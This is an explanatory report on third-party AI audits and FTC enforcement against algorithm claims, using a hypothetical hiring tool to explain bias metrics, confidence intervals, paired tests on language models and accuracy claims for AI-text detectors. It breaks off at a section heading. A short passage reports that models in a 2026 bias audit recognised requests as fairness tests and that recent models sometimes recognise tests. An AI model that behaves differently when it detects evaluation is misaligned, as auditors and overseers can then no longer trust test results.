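# Third-party AI audits: what independent auditors can verify, and how the US Federal Trade Commission polices claims about algorithms

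## What is a third-party AI audit, and where does the FTC come in?

In a third-party AI audit, an organization outside the company that built or uses an AI system examines the system, or claims about it, against stated criteria. The auditor can be a specialist firm, a big accounting firm, a non-profit, a university group or a public agency. Some companies commission audits to find faults early or to reassure customers, while others are required to by law. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces AI auditing as an area of research to a 2014 article.

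The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business conduct. Deceiving customers is unlawful whatever the product, so the FTC also polices the claims companies make about their algorithms. An auditor and an FTC lawyer might examine the same claim on a company's website, but they have very different powers.

In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a program that reads job applications and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. A retail chain buys it and interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. The software company's website describes the tool as "accurate and free of bias". The software company is the *developer*, the company that builds an AI system, and the retail chain is the *deployer*, the company that uses it on people.

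### The four parts of an audit

Researchers word their definitions differently, but a usable audit has an object, a criterion, evidence and a report that someone can rely on.

The object of an audit is what the auditor examines. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) insist on a concrete object. Their survey of the academic literature left out studies of fairness in the abstract and studies of models that the researchers had trained themselves as illustrations. For the hiring tool, a proper object would be a particular version of the software, as the retail chain set it up, over stated months, because "our AI" is too vague to audit.

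The criterion is the standard that the object has to meet. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, ask for conditions that an auditor can observe or verify, precise enough to support an unambiguous opinion. "Treats applicants fairly" is too vague unless the criterion specifies which groups, which outcome and how large a difference counts. Criteria are a weak point in the research. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on audits of whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies cited an established standard or certification. In aerospace, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a named quality standard. However, over 66% of the audits in the review were concepts or proposals, so the 5% figure describes the literature better than it describes the audits companies buy.

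An auditor can get evidence in two ways. In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. In an indirect verification, the company runs the tests and hands over the results, and the auditor judges how well it did the work. Lam and colleagues, who wrote from an audit firm, based their framework on indirect verification. They argue that it is more efficient and that an auditor who ran the tests would be too close to them to judge them, but they concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. Readers of an audit need to know which method the auditor used, because an indirect audit of the hiring tool depends on the numbers the developer supplied.

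*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, recommends that an audit report state its scope, level of confidence, conclusions and reasoning, and the conditions under which the conclusions hold. Lam and colleagues say that an audit must also reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, and that at least part of the result must be public. When they wrote, neither the results nor the procedures of most audits were published, often because of auditors' confidentiality agreements with clients. A private report may help the developer fix its tool, but the retail chain and its applicants cannot rely on it if they have not seen it.

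### Neighbours of the audit

A company's own testing is often called a first-party audit. The developer's engineers know the hiring tool best, but they work for the business that loses money if it looks bad. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses "second-party audit" to mean that a customer checks its supplier, or hires someone to do so, usually against the terms of a contract. If the retail chain hired a statistician to check the tool before renewing its licence, that would be a second-party audit, done for the chain's benefit.

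Writers disagree about whether an auditor paid by the developer counts as a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), in discussing European audit rules, calls such auditors second-party and keeps "third party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", even if the law requires the audit. Lam and colleagues allow auditors to take a fee from the audited company if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. In the broadest usage, a paid outside firm is still a third party, but the fee is a reason to examine its independence closely.

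Other neighbours differ from an audit in what they produce:

- A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A good score on a public set of sample CVs tells the retail chain little about its own applicants. An auditor can use a benchmark as evidence, but still has to connect the score to the claim in question.
- An *impact assessment* asks, in an open-ended way, what harm a system might do. The organisation responsible for the system usually carries it out, and the result is a list of risks with no pass or fail. It can ask whether the retail chain should score people by software at all, which most audits leave alone.
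- A *certification* is a formal decision that something meets a standard. It often rests on an external audit, but a buyer may see only the certificate and none of the reasoning.

### Invited and uninvited audits

In an invited audit, the company agrees to be examined and gives the auditor access, which may include confidential material that outsiders can't get. According to Brundage and colleagues, however, developers of the most capable models usually grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

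Journalists, academics and campaign groups carry out uninvited audits, using whatever they can access from outside. A newspaper could submit pairs of applications to the hiring tool, identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the scores. Such audits have mattered a great deal, and Raji and colleagues give the example of Gender Shades, an outside audit of facial recognition. Before it, the US government's standards institute did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of such software, so the tests missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

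*Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes companies using anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data.

Researchers disagree about whether uninvited scrutiny counts as an "audit". Raji and colleagues praise it but note that by convention it isn't called one. Lam and colleagues follow that convention because the investigators lack adequate access, while Birhane and colleagues do count it. The name matters less than the difference in what uninvited and invited examinations can show. One well-run uninvited test that finds a large gap between men and women is enough to refute the claim "free of bias". If the same test found no gap, it would not confirm the claim, because the newspaper tried only the applications it thought of. An invited auditor has a better chance of confirming something, provided the company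 did not steer the examination away from problems.

Companies can also use the work of uninvited auditors in their advertising. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed that a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, showed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups. Raji and colleagues note that the claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces.

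### Models, systems and companies

Mökander and colleagues distinguish between audits of a model, audits of an application built on it, and audits of how the company behind the model governs its work. All three can be called "AI audits", but they are used to answer different questions.

The model in the hiring tool turns an application into a score. The system in use also includes the application form, the chain's cut-off of 70 and any recruiter who can overrule the result. Suppose an auditor looks only at the model and finds that men and women both average 60. Suppose also that men's scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 against 8 for women. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 25% of men and 11% of women reach 70, so men are more than twice as likely to get an interview. If the auditor concluded from the equal averages that the whole system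 treats men and women equally, that would be what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error".

An audit of the company's processes examines, for example, how the developer chose its training data, who approves a release and what happens to complaints. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) prefer to reserve "audit" for examining a system's outcomes and to call the combination of process and outcomes "assurance", as some accountants do. Other researchers use "audit" for both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, without trying to prove, that better processes lead to better systems. So a developer could pass a process audit and still sell a biased tool, though a buyer can learn from the audit whether anyone at the company would be likely to notice the bias.

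### Three kinds of access

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the company lets the auditor see. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, except "outside-the-box", which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added.

With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. For the hiring tool, that means submitting applications and reading the scores.

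With *white-box access*, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input).

*Outside-the-box access* is access to information about how people built the system and how they use it, including training data, documents, logs, and staff who can answer questions. It is separate from white-box access, not a higher grade of it, because an auditor might have every document and no weights, or the reverse. Some writers, including Brundage and colleagues, count training data as part of white-box access, but the separation is useful for the hiring tool. An auditor needs the company's records to find out what the developer measured "accurate" against, and the weights would be little help.

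### The claims inside "accurate and free of bias"

The slogan is five words long. A buyer could reasonably take it to mean all of the following:

1. The scores predict something worth predicting. This might be how well people do the job a year later, or only whether past recruiters would have liked them.
2. The predictions are good by comparison with some alternative, such as the chain's old way of choosing whom to interview.
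3. The predictions are equally good for men and women, for each ethnic group, and so on.
4. Members of different groups reach the cut-off at similar rates.
5. The model does not rely on sex or race, or on stand-ins for them such as a postcode.
6. Everything above is true of the version now on sale and of each customer's own applicants.
7. The developer has evidence for what it says.

A tool might pass claim 4 and fail claim 5. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. Mökander and colleagues note that some definitions of fairness exclude one another, so the developer may be able to meet one reading of "free of bias" only by failing another. Testing also can't establish that a tool is entirely "free" of bias, because a test on a finite number of applicants can't show that a difference is zero,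 though it might show that the difference is probably small.

### What the FTC does

Congress created the FTC in 1914, and the agency's two main jobs are protecting consumers and protecting competition. Its consumer protection work rests largely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC (2025) explains that deception involves misleading reasonable consumers about something material. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Section 5 therefore covers both what a company says, such as the developer's slogan, and what it does. In principle, it would also apply to an audit firm that sold worthless certificates, since the firm is also a business making claims to customers.

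In a consumer protection case, the FTC can compel evidence by issuing a civil investigative demand, which requires the recipient to produce documents, give testimony or answer questions in writing. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand. An invited auditor has to negotiate for this kind of material, and an uninvited one will probably never see it. According to Stanford HAI, the researcher Deborah Raji proposed in 2021 that the FTC share its access with qualified outside auditors.

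When the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, it can bring a case before an administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. The company can fight the case or settle by accepting a consent order without admitting liability. A company that violates a final order can face civil penalties. Investigations are generally confidential, so outsiders may hear nothing until there is a complaint or a settlement. The agency can also write rules against unfair or deceptive practices that it finds to be prevalent.

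The FTC's summary of the Act lists powers to prevent unlawful practices, seek redress, make rules, investigate and report, but no power to issue licences or approve products before sale. The developer therefore needs no FTC approval to sell the hiring tool, the retail chain needs none to use it, and the auditor needs no FTC licence. The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, reviews AI-enabled medical devices before they reach the market. Banks, federal credit unions and common carriers, such as telephone companies, are exempt from the FTC's investigative powers.

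A president can now remove FTC commissioners over policy, which qualifies the common description of the FTC as an independent agency. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had acted lawfully in dismissing an FTC commissioner without cause, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The claims the FTC chooses to pursue may therefore depend more directly on who is president.

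## How does an auditor measure bias, and how certain is the result?

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to the retail chain in a year, and 60 of the women and 80 of the men score 70 or more and get an interview. Most bias audits begin with counts like these. An auditor can calculate a measure of bias from them in a minute, but needs much longer to work out how far to trust it.

### From counts to ratios

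A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, which here is an interview:

selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

The women's rate is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%, and the men's is 80 ÷ 200, or 40%. To get the *impact ratio*, the auditor divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's:

impact ratio = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

Women therefore reach the interview stage at three-quarters of the men's rate. The auditor could also subtract. The *demographic parity gap*, which Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use as their measure of fairness, is the difference between two groups' average outcomes:

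gap = average outcome in the better-off group − average outcome in the other group

If an interview counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the gap is 10 percentage points. The size of the gap depends on which outcome the auditor averages. In the earlier example, men and women both averaged 60 but men's scores were more spread out, so the gap was zero in average scores and about 14 percentage points in interview rates.

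Under the *four-fifths rule*, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so 0.75 would attract attention. The rule comes from US federal guidelines of 1978, which say that federal agencies will "generally" regard such a ratio as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A smaller difference can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. Raghavan and Kim (2026) object to computer scientists' use of the rule as a measure of legal compliance. They point out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it will often flag harmless practices and miss ones that deserve scrutiny. For example, an employer that selects 70% of one group and 85% of another passes with a ratio of 0.82, despite a gap of 15 points, while an employer that selects 3% and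 4% fails with a ratio of 0.75 and a gap of one point.

The four-fifths rule is also losing official support. On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda gave January 2027 as the effective date, and that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Employers also remain liable for "disparate impact", harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. Auditors can still use 0.8 as a benchmark, but an audit report should describe it as a convention.

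### How much of the difference could be luck?

The impact ratio for last year's 400 applicants is exactly 0.75, but it is only an estimate of how the tool will treat future applicants. Last year's applicants are a sample, and in another year the same tool might have selected 55 women and 85 men, or 68 women and 72 men.

Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty on the logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise far above one, and taking the logarithm makes the errors roughly symmetrical. If the two selection rates are r₁ and r₂, and the groups contain n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

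SE = √( (1 − r₁)/(n₁r₁) + (1 − r₂)/(n₂r₂) )

For the chain, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(0.7/60 + 0.6/80), or about 0.138. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the logarithm of 0.75. Converted back into ratios, the interval is 0.57 to 0.98. Intervals calculated this way contain the true ratio about 95 times in 100.

| People in each group | Standard error of the log ratio | 95% interval for the impact ratio |
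|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.138 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 0.044 | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

With 200 people in each group, the interval just excludes 1, so the auditor has some evidence that the rates differ but can't tell whether the difference is severe or trivial. Even with 2,000 people in each group, the auditor can't tell whether the ratio is above or below 0.8. That takes about 3,540 people in each group if the ratio is 0.75, and about 89,000 if it is 0.79.

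Few employers have that many applicants. An auditor can get closer by pooling data from all the developer's customers, but the result then describes a mix of customers, some of whom may use a cut-off of 50 and others 90. Still, an auditor's greatest need here is usually more data. Goyal and colleagues found that more data improved estimates of the demographic parity gap more than deeper access to the model did.

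The formula also assumes that applicants are independent of one another. If one man applies for ten jobs at the chain and gets about the same score each time, he provides far less information than ten men would. An auditor who counts him as ten applicants will report an interval that is too narrow.

A test of statistical significance checks whether chance alone could plausibly explain a difference. It can disagree with the four-fifths rule, so it isn't a substitute for that rule. If an employer selects 39% of 50,000 women and 40% of 50,000 men, the difference is statistically significant, but the impact ratio is 0.98, well above the 0.8 threshold. If a small shop interviews 6 of 20 women and 8 of 20 men, the ratio is 0.75, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Interviewing one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.88. US courts have used both kinds of test, so the choice can affect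 the outcome of a case.

The problem gets worse when the auditor looks at sex and race together, as an auditor should, since a tool might treat Black men and white women well and Black women badly. Suppose the chain has 4,000 applicants and interviews 30% of the 200 Asian women and 40% of the 1,200 white men. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.94. The large number of white men hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of Asian women.

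Having many groups causes a separate problem. The seven race and ethnicity categories common in US hiring audits, split by sex, make fourteen groups. If each group contains 100 people and the tool selects from every group at a true rate of 35%, luck alone would typically produce a highest observed rate of about 43% and a lowest of about 27%. The impact ratio would then be roughly 0.62, even though the tool treats everyone alike. The impact ratio is prone to this error because it divides by the highest observed rate, whichever group that comes from. An auditor can compensate by correcting for the number of comparisons or by choosing the comparison group in advance. New York City's law also permits leaving out the smallest groups, which avoids noisy ratios but provides no result for the people in those groups.

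### Who belongs to which group?

All of these calculations assume that the auditor knows each applicant's sex and race, but applicants often decline to say, and some employers never ask. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues studied 116 published bias audits of hiring tools and found that 83% reported that race or sex information was missing for some applicants. In several audits, it was missing for more than half of them.

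Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the applicants of unknown group belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none of them or all of them:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applied + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

Suppose the chain interviewed 300 of the 1,000 applicants it knows are women and 400 of the 1,000 it knows are men, and another 200 applicants left the question blank. If all 200 were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 25% (300 ÷ 1,200), if none of them were interviewed, to 42% (500 ÷ 1,200), if all of them were. The men's rate would stay at 40%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.04, even though only one applicant in eleven left the question blank.

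When Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the bounds rest on an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. The true figure depends on why people leave the question blank, which the auditor usually doesn't know. A larger sample doesn't reduce this uncertainty if the same proportion of applicants leaves the question blank.

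Some auditors fill gaps in the data by guessing sex from first names, and race from surnames and addresses. A common method for race starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe themselves, then adjusts the probabilities for the racial makeup of the applicant's neighbourhood. The guesses can be reasonable on average but wrong for many individuals, and the errors tend to hide disparities.

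Suppose 1,000 women have a true selection rate of 30%, 1,000 men have a true rate of 40%, and the auditor's labelling method mislabels 15% of each. The group labelled "women" then consists of 850 women and 150 men, and its selection rate is 31.5%. The group labelled "men" has a rate of 38.5%. These labelling errors raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.82, so the tool wrongly passes the four-fifths rule. With a million applicants and the same error rate, the confidence interval would be very narrow, but the ratio would still be wrong.

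That example assumes the errors fall at random within each group, which they probably don't. A Black applicant who has a surname common among white people and lives in a mostly white area is especially likely to be mislabeled, and might also differ from other Black applicants in schooling or work history. Such errors can push the ratio in either direction. An auditor who has self-reported data for some applicants can check the guesses against it to learn at least how often the method fails.

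### Fairness measures that conflict

An impact ratio takes no account of whether the people selected were suitable. A developer might object that its tool simply recommends the best candidates, and that one group happened to contain more of them. To examine that defence, an auditor needs measures that compare the tool's predictions with what people turn out to be like. Suppose, unrealistically, that the auditor knows which applicants would do the job well, and call their share of a group its *base rate*, p. Three more quantities matter:

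- The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of suitable applicants who get an interview.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unsuitable applicants who get one.
- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of interviewed applicants who are suitable.

A tool has *equal error rates* if its false positive rate and its false negative rate, the share of suitable applicants it turns away (1 − TPR), are each the same for every group. It has *predictive parity* if its PPV is the same for every group, so that men who score 70 or more are as likely to be suitable as women who do. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that an imperfect tool cannot meet both criteria when base rates differ between groups, even though both sound like minimum requirements for a fair tool.

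The proof is short. Take a group of N people. The suitable ones who get an interview number N × p × TPR. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people who also get one. The group contains N × (1 − p) unsuitable people in total, so

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. For example, PPV and TPR could both be 0.8 in each group, while half of group A and a fifth of group B would do the job well.

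| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and interviewed | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable | 500 | 800 |
| Unsuitable and interviewed | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable applicant from group B. The impact ratio is 0.4, so the tool also falls far below the four-fifths threshold, even though 80% of the people interviewed from each group are suitable. The developer could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20 by interviewing another 120 unsuitable applicants, but then only half of group B's interviews would go to suitable people. Recruiters might soon distrust the tool's recommendations for that group.

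Chouldechova was writing about a public dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates.

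The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes, and it shrinks as either condition comes closer to being met. Base rates can also be wrong, because they are calculated from past records. If the chain's managers rated women's work unfairly low, women's apparent base rate would be too low, and a tool could have perfect predictive parity when measured against those unfair ratings.

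An auditor can't calculate which measure of fairness should count, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The auditor and the client therefore need to choose the measure before anyone sees the results. Gerchick and colleagues describe a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks whichever data or models produce the most favorable results. Since fairness measures conflict, an auditor who calculates enough of them will usually find one that makes the system look fair.

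### Paired tests

In a paired test, like the newspaper's in the earlier example, the auditor invents pairs of candidates who differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name. The auditor therefore knows each candidate's group, and base rates don't affect the comparison because the two candidates in each pair are equally suitable. Researchers have tested human recruiters this way for decades and have recently begun testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

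Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one of the largest such audits. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or white. Fourteen models read each profile separately, with instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to inviting the candidate to a telephone interview.

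Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers carry information about bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, produced 1,396 such pairs. The white-sounding name won in 953 of them and the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-sounding names, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.43. According to Gao and colleagues, a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US firms found a gap of 1.6 points.

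None of the thirteen models released in 2024 or later repeated that result. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models in that comparison favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either race or gender.

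Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest racial gap, which corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The model would easily pass the four-fifths rule even though it treats otherwise identical candidates differently because of their names. A tool that marks down postcodes where mostly Black applicants live could pass a paired test, because both candidates in a pair have the same postcode, and still produce a very low impact ratio. A careful auditor would therefore want both a paired test and an impact ratio.

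A small average gap can also hide inconsistent treatment of individual candidates. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total, even though only their names differed. These differences nearly cancelled out, leaving a gap of 0.16 points and no detectable preference between the groups.

The design of the test can also affect the verdict. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by between 1% and 3%. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women by 1.85 points in the interview decisions that Gao and colleagues collected. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different tasks and different signs of gender. Keita and colleagues varied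 titles and pronouns as well as names, and they described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". They then tested these signs separately on 300 of the CVs. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

A name is a poor stand-in for race. It also suggests education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues note, so a model that reacts to a name may be reacting to class.

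Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied only the names on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients' notes. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction. To check what their test could detect, they planted artificial disparities in the patient rankings. The test recovered large disparities well (0.48 of a planted 0.50) but could not reliably distinguish the smallest ones from zero. More audits that find no bias should include a check like this, because a test can also find no bias when it is too weak to detect it.

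Vohra and Ravikiran found that the order of the applications affected the rankings at least as much as any demographic difference they measured, with models tending to favour whichever candidate came first. When the auditors showed a model four copies of one application under names suggesting different races, it ranked all four as equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. To learn anything from the rankings, the auditors had to hide the comparison among candidates of varying quality. The retail chain's real applicants don't arrive as identical copies, so a tool's behaviour on an obvious paired test may be a poor guide to how it treats them.

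### Questions the figures can't answer

None of these figures shows whether the tool can pick good employees. A program that gave every applicant a random score would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large sample. It would also do well on paired tests, because its scores wouldn't depend on the applicant's name. The error rates are more relevant, but the chain can observe job performance only for the people it hired.

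An impact ratio also doesn't show what caused the disparity. The chain's 0.75 might arise because the model learned from past recruiters who preferred men, because the application form asks about night shifts, or because the men who applied that year had more experience in shops. A paired test can rule some explanations in or out, one at a time. To choose among the rest, the auditor needs to know how the developer built the tool and what the chain asked it to do.

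People who never applied are missing from every calculation. If the chain's advertisements put off all but the most experienced women, those who do apply may score very well, and the impact ratio could reach 1 while the chain hires hardly any women. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a smaller difference may count as adverse impact if the employer's actions discouraged applicants disproportionately, and a larger one may not if special recruiting made the pool of applicants atypical.

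An auditor also cannot tell from a ratio whether the chain broke the law. Under US employment law, an employer can defend a practice that has an adverse impact by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, which selection rates cannot establish. The EEOC's commissioners disagree about how much a disparity should count even as a warning. WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that at its December meeting the commission also stopped requiring large employers to submit yearly figures on the race and sex of their staff. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, argued that such figures encourage people to assume that any disparity results from discrimination, and push companies towards illegal quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that discrimination would be harder to prove without the figures, and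 gave the example of a waste company that had employed one woman among roughly 50 workers over four years. The EEOC's lawsuit against that company ended in a settlement in April 2026. It relied on more than the count, alleging that the company had routinely turned away qualified women who applied to drive its trucks.

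## Can an auditor confirm a claim about accuracy?

The other half of the software company's slogan, "accurate", can't be tested until someone decides what the tool has to get right, for whom and how often. An auditor might rewrite it as "At least 80% of the people the retail chain hired in 2026 with scores of 70 or more earned a satisfactory rating in their first year." An auditor can test that statement, but only after the new employees' first year is over. It also covers much less than the slogan, and leaves out everyone the chain turned away.

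Suppose a company sells a program that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of text, and advertises it as "98% accurate". To check this claim, an auditor has to choose which texts to test, find out who wrote them, keep the texts away from the developer, decide which errors to count, and work out how much of the result could be due to chance.

### Choosing the texts

Suppose the detector is right 98% of the time on academic essays and 55% of the time on other writing, such as emails and product reviews. Its overall accuracy depends on how much of each it meets:

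overall accuracy = (share of essays × 0.98) + (share of other texts × 0.55)

The same detector is right 93.7% of the time at a university where nine-tenths of the texts are essays, but only (0.1 × 0.98) + (0.9 × 0.55), or 59.3%, of the time at a marketing agency where nine-tenths are other writing. That is not much better than tossing a coin. A gap of this kind led to the FTC's case against Workado, which sold an AI-text detector.

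The auditor should therefore sample the texts that customers check. If customers check very different kinds of text, reporting results for each kind separately is better, because a buyer can then put its own mix into the formula.

### Finding the right answers

To score the detector, the auditor also needs each text correctly labeled as human or AI writing. Student essays from 2026 are poor examples of human writing because some students will have used AI. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a detector that is actually right 99% of the time will score only about 97%, so the auditor could not confirm a claim of 99%.

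Essays written before chatbots existed would have more reliable labels. But if all the human texts are old and all the AI texts are new, the detector might do well just by detecting dated topics. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a labelling problem in photo databases. If one person appears under two identities, a correct match between the two records counts as an error.

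### Keeping the test away from the developer

If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well by having learned the answers. Suppose the detector was trained on 300 of the 1,000 test texts. If it gets all 300 right but only 70% of the other 700, it will score 79%, although customers should expect 70% on new texts. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, so any test published there could end up in their training data.

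Leakage can inflate a score even without exact copies. The same student's essays may appear in both the training data and the test, or an input such as a file name may give away the answer. An auditor with only black-box access can't search the training data for overlaps. The usual remedy is to write or collect new test material and keep it private.

Private test material also becomes less reliable if the developer can keep trying. If a developer runs 20 versions of a detector on the same 400 texts, and each version is truly 80% accurate and makes its errors independently, the best will typically score about 84% by luck. Keeping a test secret also can't guarantee that a model will behave normally during it, because recent models sometimes recognise tests, as Vohra and Ravikiran found in their 2026 bias audit.

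### Choosing a measure and a margin of error

A single accuracy percentage can be nearly meaningless. If AI wrote only 2% of the texts a customer checks, a program that answers "human" every time is 98% accurate but never detects AI writing. The auditor should instead report the false negative rate (AI texts missed) and the false positive rate (human texts wrongly flagged), which matters most to a student accused of cheating.

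Many tools produce a score, and the customer picks the threshold that triggers an alert. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but increases misses. To compare tools without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For the detector, this is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A good AUROC doesn't show that any particular threshold works well.

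The margin of error for an accuracy figure p, measured on n independent texts, comes from its standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n )

If the detector gets 980 of 1,000 texts right, the 95% interval runs from about 97.1% to 98.9%. This is consistent with "98% accurate" but doesn't confirm "at least 98%". The detector would need to get about 989 right for the whole interval to be above 98%. Refuting a claim usually takes a much smaller sample. If the detector gets 55 of 100 texts right, the interval is about 45% to 65%, so the 98% claim is false for that kind of text.

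Published results should include the margin of error. NIST does this in its tests of iris recognition. For example, a May 2026 result gives one system's miss rate as 0.51%, plus or minus 0.07 percentage points at 90% confidence.

### Ruling out rare failures

Some claims concern failures that should almost never happen, such as a door camera letting a stranger into a building. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

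(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above roughly 1%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the auditor needs about 47,000 tests to reach the same conclusion.

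A test that finds no failures can therefore be less reassuring than it sounds. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, a run of 300 tests will find no failures about 74% of the time. With a million uses a year, the same system would fail about 1,000 times.

The bound holds only for the kinds of case in the test, so 300 tests on men without a failure are no evidence of accuracy for women. As with repeat applicants in a bias audit, 300 slight rewordings of one case count for much less than 300 separate cases. An auditor can find failures faster by choosing difficult cases, but the results won't give the failure rate in ordinary use.

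### How NIST tests face recognition

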